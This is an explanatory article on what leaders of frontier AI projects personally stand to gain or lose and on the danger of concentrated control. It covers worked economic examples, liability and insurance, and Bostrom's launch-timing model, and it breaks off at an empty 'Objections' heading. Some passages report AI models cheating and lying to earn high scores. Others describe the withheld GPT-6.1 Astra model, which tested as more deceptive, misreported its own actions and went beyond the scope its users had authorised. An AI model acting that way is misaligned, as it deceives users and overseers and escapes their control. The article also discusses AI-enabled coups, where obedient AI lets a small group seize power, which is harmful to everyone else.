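# Personal stakes and concentrated control among the leaders of transformative AI projects

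## Who leads these projects, what they decide and what they have at stake

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are building artificial intelligence (AI) that their leaders expect to change society more deeply than almost any earlier technology. Several of those leaders have also warned that it could end human life. A few people are making decisions whose results, good or bad, would affect everyone, including themselves, and writers on AI disagree about whether the leaders' own exposure to the results should reassure anyone. Part of the dispute is about personal stakes, meaning what a leader stands to gain or lose from the project. The rest is about concentrated control, where one person or a very small group can direct the most powerful AI without effective checks.

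### What the terms mean

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, predicted in *Our principles* that AI would extend human abilities far more than steam power or electricity did (Altman, 2026). Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, unlike artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is defined by what a system can do. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A system could count as AGI and still leave daily life much the same for some years if firms and governments adopted it slowly.

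Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises lectures given in November 2026 by Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research, and thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster.

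Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. This is hard because developers do not write goals directly into a modern system. They train it by rewarding some outputs over others, and what they reward can differ from what they meant. According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano worries that present methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. Even if developers solved this problem, an aligned system would serve its makers' intentions whether or not those intentions were good.

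Launch risk is the probability that putting a superintelligence into operation kills everyone. It applies to one system on one date, so further safety work before the launch could lower it. Most figures in public debate measure something broader. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which people might survive. Christiano's figure of roughly 50% is not strictly a launch risk either, because it is the chance of an AI takeover if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

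Some critics reject such numbers altogether. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers with long experience of environmental controversies, argues that seemingly precise probabilities of catastrophe hide the assumptions behind them, and that examining the pathways to harm is more useful. The writers still think software could do terrible damage, even without being autonomous. Their objection is a fair warning about how to use the term "launch risk", because nobody has measured one and every figure for it is a judgment. The concept is still useful for argument, because we can ask, without knowing which figure is right, what a leader would do if they believed the risk was 1% or 20%.

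### The leaders and their decisions

A project leader here is someone who has the final say over whether and how a leading AI project trains, releases or halts a system. Job titles are only a rough guide to who has that authority.

At OpenAI, Altman is chief executive, Greg Brockman is president and Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist, according to People Matters' December 2026 article *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Dario Amodei is chief executive and Daniela Amodei is president and chair of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists them among seven co-founders who will together hold just over half of the votes on general shareholder matters, so it is less clear that Anthropic has a single leader.

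*The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) names Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI as the leaders of three other American projects. Hassabis runs his laboratory inside a company led by Sundar Pichai, so someone above him may make the final decision on a large enough matter. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; DeepSeek, founded by Liang Wenfeng; and Moonshot AI, co-founded by Yang Zhilin.

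The earliest decision to reach these leaders is what to train. It covers the size and purpose of the next model, the behaviour that training will reward and, increasingly, how much of the work to hand over to AI. Anthropic addressed this last question in its prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that the company could lose sight of parts of its own operations as a result. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same document as a plan to hand over more of this work to AI. He says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI.

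A company decides when to release a model, who may use it and for what. Anthropic refused to let the United States government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Nolan recounts that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

In late September 2026, a day before its annual developers' conference, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model built to handle complex tasks with less human supervision. It had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it did worse in two safety evaluations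 and fell short on staying within the scope its users had authorised. She explained that the company had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

OpenAI set that bar itself, and the decision was narrower than a halt. By 19 November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz listed among the month's new models in *AI #195*. Whether to stop work altogether is a separate decision, which each company has also made for itself. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work, while Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were solid enough to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a public split between the two companies.

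OpenAI's leaders have said for years that choices about powerful AI should not be theirs alone. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards among developers in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, explaining that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Pillay quotes Hassabis as saying in February 2025 that the people leading this technology carry a huge amount of responsibility, "probably too much", and Amodei as saying a month later that almost every decision he makes is "balanced on the edge of a knife", because humanity could lose control if he builds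 too fast and authoritarian countries could win if he builds too slowly.

### What a leader has at stake

Some of what a leader stands to gain or lose is the common lot of everyone alive. The rest comes with the position.

| Stake | What the leader could gain or lose | Shared, or the leader's own? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Death, if a superintelligence kills everyone | Shared with everyone, equally |
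| Longer life | Extra healthy years, if AI speeds up medicine | Shared with everyone the treatments reach; most urgent for the old and the ill |
| Wealth | The value of a holding in the company | The leader's own, though co-founders, staff and investors have holdings too |
| Power | A say over systems on which others depend | The leader's own |
| Reputation | Credit or blame for the outcome | The leader's own |
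| Legal liability | Lawsuits, fines or prosecution | The leader's own, alongside the company's |
| Physical safety | Threats or attacks by opponents | The leader's own, with family and close staff |

Wealth is the easiest of these to document. Financial Express gives the holdings of Anthropic's founders as of 30 September 2026. Dario Amodei had about 245 million shares and each of the other six between 241 and 244 million, so the chief executive's holding is less than 2% larger than the smallest of the seven. At Anthropic, then, running the company adds almost nothing to a founder's stake in shares. What sets Amodei apart from a co-founder with a lesser role is power and public standing. Anthropic treats his standing as a matter of business as well: Nolan notes that the prospectus includes Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors, next to competition, regulation and the end of humanity.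 (Amodei himself has put the chance of the last at 10% to 25%.)

Legal liability is harder to assess because it depends on what courts would do after a kind of accident that has not yet happened. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. That warning concerns the company's exposure, and a leader would not become personally liable just because the company could not pay.

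If a superintelligence killed everyone, no courts or markets would remain, and the leader's only stake would be survival, which everyone shares. The leader's wealth, reputation and legal liability matter if the project succeeds or fails less severely. A leader who withholds a finished model gives up revenue and perhaps the lead over a rival, while most of the people the delay protects never learn of it.

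### Three questions

Arguments about these leaders often run together three questions that need separate answers.

Whether a leader's stakes make them careful depends as much on what they believe as on what they want. A leader who very much wants to live may still take no precautions if they have concluded that the launch risk is close to zero.

Key-person dependence is a project's reliance on one individual whose death, error or corruption would change its course. A project with a well-intentioned leader still has this problem, because a conscientious person can fall ill or make a bad mistake.

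The head of an ordinary company can do only what enough employees will go along with. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Whoever directs an undertaking of that size has to convince a great many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. A leader with a workforce of AI systems would not need to convince all those people. Power could become concentrated in this way even if the AI did not malfunction. In a post of September 2026, which The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes, Altman named two ways for AI progress to go very badly: humans could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in a single person or company.

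A leader's personal stakes can make her careful, but a project that relies on her alone may stop being careful if she can no longer lead it. In an invented case, Ingrid Moser, aged 45 and in good health, runs a company that is close to building a superintelligence. She puts the launch risk at 10% and wants to see her children grow up, so she holds back every model that fails a safety test. But only she has the authority to hold a model back, and her deputy considers the tests a waste of time. If Moser had a stroke, the company might launch within a month.

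Suppose instead that she stays well and her engineers solve alignment, so that the finished system does exactly what she tells it. The fear of death that made her cautious now restrains her very little, because an obedient superintelligence poses no threat to the person it obeys. What happens next depends on what else she wants and whether anyone can stop her. Making the company less dependent on Moser would not necessarily solve this problem. If she gave a committee of five the authority to hold models back, the company would stay cautious even if she had a stroke, but the five members, if they agreed, could still use the system against everybody else.

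Conversely, a reckless 80-year-old leader might head a project that cannot launch anything without an independent regulator's consent. His personal stakes would not make him careful, but his haste or death would change little as long as the regulator did its job.

Five positions have formed around these questions:

- Leaders who share the danger will be careful, because a launch that kills everyone kills them as well.
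- A leader's own mortality is a reason to hurry, because someone who will otherwise die of age or illness may accept some launch risk for the chance of a much longer life.
- No project should depend on one person, because that person may die, err or become corrupt.
- Concentrated control is itself a catastrophic risk, because a few people with obedient and very powerful AI could take power over everyone else and keep it.
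- Concentrated control can be the safer course, because a few careful people in charge may avoid dangers that many competing developers would create.

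## The view that leaders who share the danger will be careful

If a superintelligence kills everyone, its makers die too. Some people find this reassuring and argue that a project leader, like the public, wants the system to be safe before anyone switches it on. Airline passengers can think the same way about a pilot, who has as much reason as they do to check the aircraft. The argument applies even to selfish leaders. If it is right, leaders will fund alignment research even where no law requires it.

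Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has applied similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*) that if the chance of catastrophe were high, all of humanity would at some point pull together to prevent it, which gave the problem a "self-modulating aspect". *We're all in this together*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to the people in charge of AI. They will die if AI kills everyone and enjoy utopia if AI creates one, and the post treats these as almost the only possible outcomes. Yet it describes these leaders as confused people who are harming their own interests along with everyone else's, and who might change course if someone reasoned with them.

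Fear of death gives a leader a reason to make AI obedient but not to limit her own use of it, as in the case of Ingrid Moser, and outside limits would reduce her power. We should therefore expect both public-spirited and power-hungry leaders to spend heavily on alignment. OpenAI's decision to withhold the deceptive GPT-6.1 Astra fits either motive. Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass surveillance restricted a customer, not the company's own leaders. However, OpenAI's leaders have called for public oversight that would bind them too, so it would be too strong to claim that leaders make no effort to limit themselves.

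### One life against a large gain

A leader faces the same risk of death as everyone else but stands to gain far more. Suppose that launching a system exposes everyone to a 1% risk of death and that, if the system works, it is worth $10,000 to each of eight billion people. An ordinary person would pay $20,000 to remove that risk, which values a life at $2 million. The leader would gain $2 billion, counting her shares and what fame and influence are worth to her. She would pay $200 million to remove the same risk, ten thousand times as much as the ordinary person.

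| | An ordinary person | The leader |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the launch succeeds | $10,000 | $2 billion |
| Expected gain, at a 99% chance of success | $9,900 | $1.98 billion |
| Cost of a 1% risk of death | $20,000 | $200 million |
| Net value of launching | A loss of $10,100 | A gain of $1.78 billion |
| Highest launch risk worth accepting | About 0.5% | About 9% |

The launch is a good bet for the leader but a bad one for the public, whose losses total about $81 trillion. Her fear of death makes her somewhat careful. She would refuse to launch at a 20% risk, and would spend heavily to bring the risk below 9%. But she would stop being careful long before the public would want her to. If another year of safety work would halve the 1% risk but let a rival take $500 million of her gain, she would launch now, because the extra safety is worth only $100 million to her, even though it is worth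 about $10,000 to each other person.

The figures in the example are invented, but economists have estimated how much extinction risk society should accept. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner model a planner who weighs everyone's welfare and decides whether to allow transformative AI. In their numerical analysis, the planner accepts a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. Even when the risk is at the bottom of the range that AI experts give, the planner would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption every year to avoid it. These results depend heavily on how the model values survival against consumption, so the broad finding that the threshold is low is more reliable than the exact figure.

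The gap between private and public value also affects people further down. *Who Aligns the Alignment Researchers* considers someone who believes that their work has a 5% chance of lowering the risk of doom by five percentage points. If they value their own life at $6.5 million, that is worth $16,250 to them. Taking a graduate stipend instead of an entry-level software job would cost them about $440,000 over five years. If they counted all eight billion lives, the same work would be worth $400 trillion. (The post switches to $20 million per life for the second sum. At $6.5 million it would come to $130 trillion, which makes no difference to the point.)

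A defender of the shared-danger view could reply that billionaires have little use for another $2 billion and might not accept a 1% risk of death for any sum. But a leader can gain more than money. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), notes that many people have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory, a cause or a scientific discovery. He adds that someone who is not fully altruistic may accept risks that society as a whole would reject.

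Altruism offers a better defence. If the leader in the example gave each other person's interests even 1/45,000 of the weight she gives her own, the public's loss would outweigh her gain. But most people's concern for strangers does not grow in proportion to the number of strangers. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace describes someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project, and who thinks there is a 1% chance that the model threatens humanity. This person values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career. Calling off the project would badly damage their career to avert a 1% risk to humanity's future, so they deploy the model.

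A launch is not always worth the risk, even for a selfish leader. *Letter to Heads of AI labs* (2025) guesses that, by 2030, a laboratory head faces a 7.5% chance of human extinction, a 3.3% chance of becoming the world's permanent dictator and a 6.7% chance that somebody else does. The writer would refuse that gamble. He also gives the laboratory head a 25% chance of becoming a trillionaire while the race continues, but thinks this is no use to someone who will face the same gamble again within five years. He calls all his numbers guesswork. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how much a leader wants wealth and power, which outsiders cannot measure.

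### Risks a leader does not believe in

The leader in the example will not launch if she believes the risk is above about 9%. If the true risk is 15% but she believes it is 2%, she will launch.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, *Making Sense of the Death Race* responds to the objection that the makers of superintelligence would die too by listing inventors whose own work harmed them. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded, and his apprentice went on to develop better precautions. These cases are hand-picked and leave out the inventors whom fear kept safe. They show that an intelligent person can hold on to a mistaken belief even when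 their survival is at stake, but not how often this happens.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect, though they call this a guess, that some people in AI accept the case for danger in the abstract without really expecting to die. That would explain how someone could talk about the end of the world and keep working towards it. But an outsider has no good way to tell whether a leader does not feel the danger or feels it and has other motives that outweigh it.

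How people end up in these jobs is a more general reason to expect overconfidence. Someone who thinks a problem is hopeless does not found a company to solve it, so founders tend to be optimists. Competition then selects among them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists overconfidence and the "winner's curse" among the biases of the young AI industry. The term comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. If five leaders have the same stakes and make honest but different estimates of the launch risk, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to launch first, and the other four leaders' caution does not protect the public from that launch.

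The forum post that calls leaders confused implies that the remedy is to show them better arguments. That might work on some leaders, but the wealth and standing that tempt a leader to accept a known risk also give her a motive to believe the risk is small.

### Harms a leader can escape

Extinction is the only outcome in which a leader is certain to share the public's fate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace back to their source. The report gives the example of AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the price of the product does not reflect the harm to the victims. Similarly, if a company's AI replaces a million clerks, the clerks lose their wages and the company collects part of the saving.

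Some leaders have also prepared for disasters that would kill or impoverish their neighbours. *Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny*, a 2016 *New Yorker* profile by Tad Friend, reported that Altman kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and owned land on the Californian coast that he could fly to. In 2023 *Wired* reported that the plans for Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii included an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet with its own energy and food supplies. Zuckerberg has since likened it to a basement. Many rich people outside AI make similar arrangements, and owning a shelter does not show that someone would risk other people's lives. A shelter would probably be useless against a hostile superintelligence, but it could leave a leader much safer than the public in a pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help.

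A leader could gain from some catastrophes. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how a small group could seize power illegitimately by using AI in place of human supporters. It lists the leaders of frontier AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, among those most likely to try. A successful coup would benefit the people who carried it out, so concern for their own survival would give them no reason to hold back unless they expected to fail.

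Leaders who fear a coup by someone else will not necessarily guard against one by their own side. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggested that leaders who take the danger seriously might install their own allies as supervisors, so that any coup would come from their side. The commenter raised this as a possibility to consider and did not predict that it would happen.

### When a rival will launch anyway

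A leader who holds back a dangerous system saves her life only if nobody else launches a similar one. In the worked example, suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will launch if she refrains, and that the rival's system would carry the same risk and give her nothing. Refraining then removes only a tenth of the danger to her, and the highest risk she would accept rises from about 9% to 50%. If she is certain that the rival will launch, no level of risk deters her, because she will face it either way.

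Elon Musk described reasoning of this kind in June 2025. He said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make *Terminator* real. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that he then realised it was happening whether or not he took part, and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought the result would most likely be good for humanity, but said that even if it were not, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

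Expectations about rivals can also reinforce each other. Carlsmith points out that when one competitor accepts more risk, the others come under pressure to do the same or drop out, and their response puts more pressure on the first. Tan (2025) reaches a starker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the paper's formal model of a race, the size of a catastrophe that all the racers share has no effect on when they launch.

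Leaders who all believe in the danger still have a strong reason to agree on common rules, like the standards that Altman and Brockman have proposed, because each would rather have everyone wait than have everyone gamble. But a deal needs some way for each side to check that the others are keeping to it, and a wish to survive does not provide one.

### Liability, pay and insurance

Laws and contracts could make leaders liable for some of the harms they would survive. These measures cannot punish anyone after extinction, but they could still discourage the carelessness that leads to it.

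Personal liability would put a leader's own money or freedom at risk, as American law already does in some industries. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain after inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses. The prosecution had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so, not that he had meant any harm. His fine was $250. That doctrine grew out of food and drug law and does not extend to AI models in general. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, which the developer must pay.

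In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, shareholders can also sue officers on the company's behalf for ignoring serious warnings in bad faith. Any damages go to the company rather than to people outside it who were harmed. Companies can buy insurance that covers their officers' legal costs and many of the damages, which removes much of the officers' financial risk.

Historical evidence suggests that personal liability can make managers more careful. In *For Richer, For Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, when bank managers could lose their own wealth if the bank failed. New marital property laws protected wives' assets from their husbands' creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks whose managers had married later, and so had less to lose, borrowed more against their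 capital, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The timing of a wedding has little to do with a banker's judgement, so the comparison is fairly convincing. But these managers ran small banks and faced a kind of failure they understood well.

Tan proposes that the leading developer place capital in escrow, or in a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if the developer launches without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. In his two-player model, aligning the developer's choice with the public interest requires a penalty twice as large as one player's loss from global ruin. He concedes that nobody could post such a sum, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. However, in his equations the developer forfeits the money only if the system turns out to be misaligned, while in his written proposal it does so after any uncertified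 launch. If forfeiture were certain, the same equations would require a smaller deposit. At a launch risk of 10%, it would be a fifth of one player's loss from ruin, which is still far beyond any company's means. Tan also accepts that a developer might treat the lost deposit as a reasonable price for total dominance.

Pay could work in a similar way. A company could hold back part of an executive's shares or bonus for several years and cancel it after a serious accident. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022 already requires something similar for accounting errors. Companies listed on American exchanges must recover incentive pay that executives received because of misstated accounts over the previous three years, even if the executives were not at fault. The rule would not apply to an AI disaster that left the accounts correct.

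Research suggests that the form of executive pay affects how much risk executives take. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, so she gains if the share price rises above that price but loses nothing more if it falls further below it. In *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (2017), Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend used the fact that many companies set option grants in cycles of several years, so large increases often came on dates fixed well in advance, for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects at the time. They found that a 10% increase in new options raised a company's volatility by 2.8% to 4.2%, mostly because the company borrowed more.

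Ordinary shares expose executives to losses, but that has not reliably made them careful. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz compared nearly a hundred large American banks. Banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the 2008 crisis, and some evidence suggested that they did worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares beforehand and lost about $30 million each on average, which Fahlenbrach and Stulz took as a sign that they had not seen the danger coming. A leader who owns a great deal of stock, as Anthropic's founders do, is also exposed mainly to what happens to the company, and shareholders may want more risk than the public does.

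Insurance would bring in an outsider with money to lose. Insurers can charge risky customers more, inspect their practices, make them bear part of each loss and refuse cover to those who ignore safety standards. According to Trout, executives tend to neglect very rare accidents because they hold their posts for a few years and answer to investors every quarter. Pressure from insurers could counteract this. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that the benefit outweighs this drawback only under certain conditions.

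According to Trout, present insurance policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which make up most of the disasters that matter here. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. On 2025 figures, a bill of that size could have bankrupted several AI startups but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Trout's intuition is that Altman and Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. He uses this to argue that bankruptcy is a smaller part of the problem than the race for market share and the optimism of founders.

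Trout proposes that governments require a few major developers to carry insurance, for catastrophes only. A specialised insurer would provide it, ideally a mutual, whose members own it together and pay for one another's losses, so each would have a reason to want the others to be careful. He would forbid developers to meet the requirement through "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to insure itself. Extinction would remain uninsurable, but Trout expects that work to prevent smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of extinction where the two have the same causes. A deliberate seizure of power has different causes, and a group that seized power might also control the courts that decided whether it had to pay.

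## The view that a leader's own mortality is a reason to hurry

A leader who refuses to launch a superintelligence will still die, most likely of cancer, heart disease or another illness of old age. If she expects the system to cure those illnesses, delay is also dangerous to her, because she could die of one during further safety work. The fear of death that makes leaders careful in the shared-danger view could then make them hurry.

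The same reasoning applies to everyone else. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could prevent most of those deaths, tens of millions more people would die for each year it was delayed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom works this argument out mathematically in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom made his name partly by warning that AI could cause human extinction, and he still thinks the danger is serious. But he thinks launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, where a player who puts the gun down is safe.

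Bostrom asks in his paper what would be best for existing people as a whole. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist now and gives no weight to creating future people. On this view, a launch that killed everyone would be terrible because eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, but the loss of future generations would not make it worse. He does not claim that this view is correct, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. A selfish leader cares only about herself, but much of the arithmetic is the same for her.

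### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. With it, he assumes, medicine could lower everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and keep it there. People would then live for about 1,400 years on average.

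If the launch risk is x, an immediate launch gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97%.

The general rule allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. An immediate launch increases the total value of the life people can expect if

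x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The fraction is the value of the life people risk divided by the value of the life they could gain. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97% to 98.6%. If AI extended people's remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Age makes little difference at this stage. Someone with 60 years left to live should accept a risk of up to 96%, and someone with ten years left should accept up to 99%. The old have a much stronger reason to hurry than the young only if waiting would make the launch safer, because only the young have time to wait.

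### What a delay buys

Bostrom therefore adds safety progress. He assumes that the launch risk falls by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes, and he calculates which delay would give existing people the most years of life. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
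|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Bostrom posted the paper, spotted the mistake, and Bostrom's method does give 31.4.)

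An early launch can make sense when progress is very slow, because people gain little by waiting, or very fast, because they do not need to wait long. Intermediate rates of progress can favour a long delay, mostly when the initial risk is high.

In these results, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, which makes a year of life worth 3% less for each year of waiting. At that rate, an average of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life today, and an average of 40 years is worth about 18. The threshold for an immediate launch falls from 97% to about 44%.

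Risk aversion also matters. Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin to decide whether they die at once or live twice as long. He represents this reluctance with a formula in which each extra year adds less value than the one before, and sets its strength at 0.26, a typical value from health economics. Someone with this fairly mild degree of risk aversion would accept a 50% chance of immediate death for a life slightly more than two and a half times as long. On its own, this much risk aversion lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93%.

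The next table shows how the best delay changes as Bostrom adds these assumptions, when the launch risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, and life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

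At this rate of progress, none of these changes delays the launch by many decades, but the risk remaining at launch is large. In the last row, someone who starts from a 50% risk and waits 8.4 years still faces a risk of about 21% at launch.

Bostrom's later models drop the assumption of steady progress. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study the system and use its help. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. Whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which ends when the risk has roughly halved and the rate drops to 5% a year. Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing before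 putting it into full use.

He also considers developers who run safety tests during the pause and launch earlier if the system passes. This works better than fixing a date in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on the test results. All these findings depend on assumed rates of progress. Nobody knows how quickly safety work lowers launch risk, so the tables are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for deciding how long to wait.

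### Whose chance of dying counts

A simpler model, which Bostrom attributes to Binder (2021), shows more clearly why a leader and the public might disagree about the launch date. It includes only the chance of being alive for a successful launch and leaves out the value of the years before it.

Let p be the launch risk and s the share of it that safety work removes each year. Let h be background mortality, the yearly chance of dying from something other than the launch. Waiting another year lowers the launch risk by s × p. But there is a chance h of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p, so the wait costs h × (1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and the best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

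p = h / (h + s).

Someone with 40 years left has a background mortality of about 2.5% a year. If safety work removes a tenth of the launch risk each year, then at a launch risk of 30%, waiting a year removes 3 percentage points of risk and adds 1.75 from background mortality, so she should wait. At 10%, waiting removes 1 point and adds 2.25, so she should already have launched. The two effects are equal at a launch risk of 20%.

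For humanity as a whole, h is the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction. If h is 0.1%, humanity should wait until the launch risk is far lower.

| | Background mortality | Best launch risk | Wait if the risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0.1% a year | About 1% | 39 years |
| A person with 40 years left | 2.5% a year | 20% | 9 years |
| A person with 10 years left | 10% a year | 50% | None |

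The person expected to live ten more years has only about a 2% chance of living another 39, so humanity's best date is almost worthless to her. Humanity has a 50% chance of surviving if she launches today and about a 95% chance if she waits until that date. If she cares only about her own survival, she can prefer the earlier launch without being reckless or misinformed.

The table also shows how much depends on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people now alive. Someone who wants humanity to continue should use the figures in the top row, while someone who holds the person-affecting view should use figures closer to those in the middle row, because nearly all existing people will die within a century even if humanity survives.

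However, assuming a constant death rate overstates the harm of a short delay. If 2.5% of the world's eight billion people died each year, there would be 200 million deaths, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today are fairly young and will face most of their risk of death later. At the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the formula gives about 7% instead of 20% as the best level of risk at which to launch, though this figure would rise as people now alive grew older. Bostrom's basic model also assumes a constant 2.5% and leads to almost the same formula, so the case for waiting a few years is stronger than his tables suggest.

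### How a safety technique could raise the risk

Suppose the launch risk is 40% and a selfish leader with 40 years left controls the only system. He plans to launch when the risk falls to 20%, which will take about seven years at the usual rate of progress. But in five years, governments will set up a regulator with the power to stop him, and it will make him wait until the risk falls to 1%. Humanity's total risk of extinction is then about 5%, including the risk from other causes during the long wait.

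Now suppose a researcher publishes a technique that immediately halves the launch risk, to 20%. The leader launches the same day, before the regulator exists, so the technique worsens humanity's prospects even though it makes the system safer.

This happens only if something would have stopped the leader later. Without the regulator, he would launch at a 20% risk with or without the technique, and publication would only make him launch sooner. A technique that instead doubled the rate of future safety progress, from 10% a year to 20%, would lower the risk at which he prefers to launch from 20% to 11%, because he would gain more by waiting. Researchers therefore have no general reason to keep safety work secret, but a one-off improvement could be dangerous if it arrives before anyone can overrule a leader in a hurry.

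### Objections to the argument

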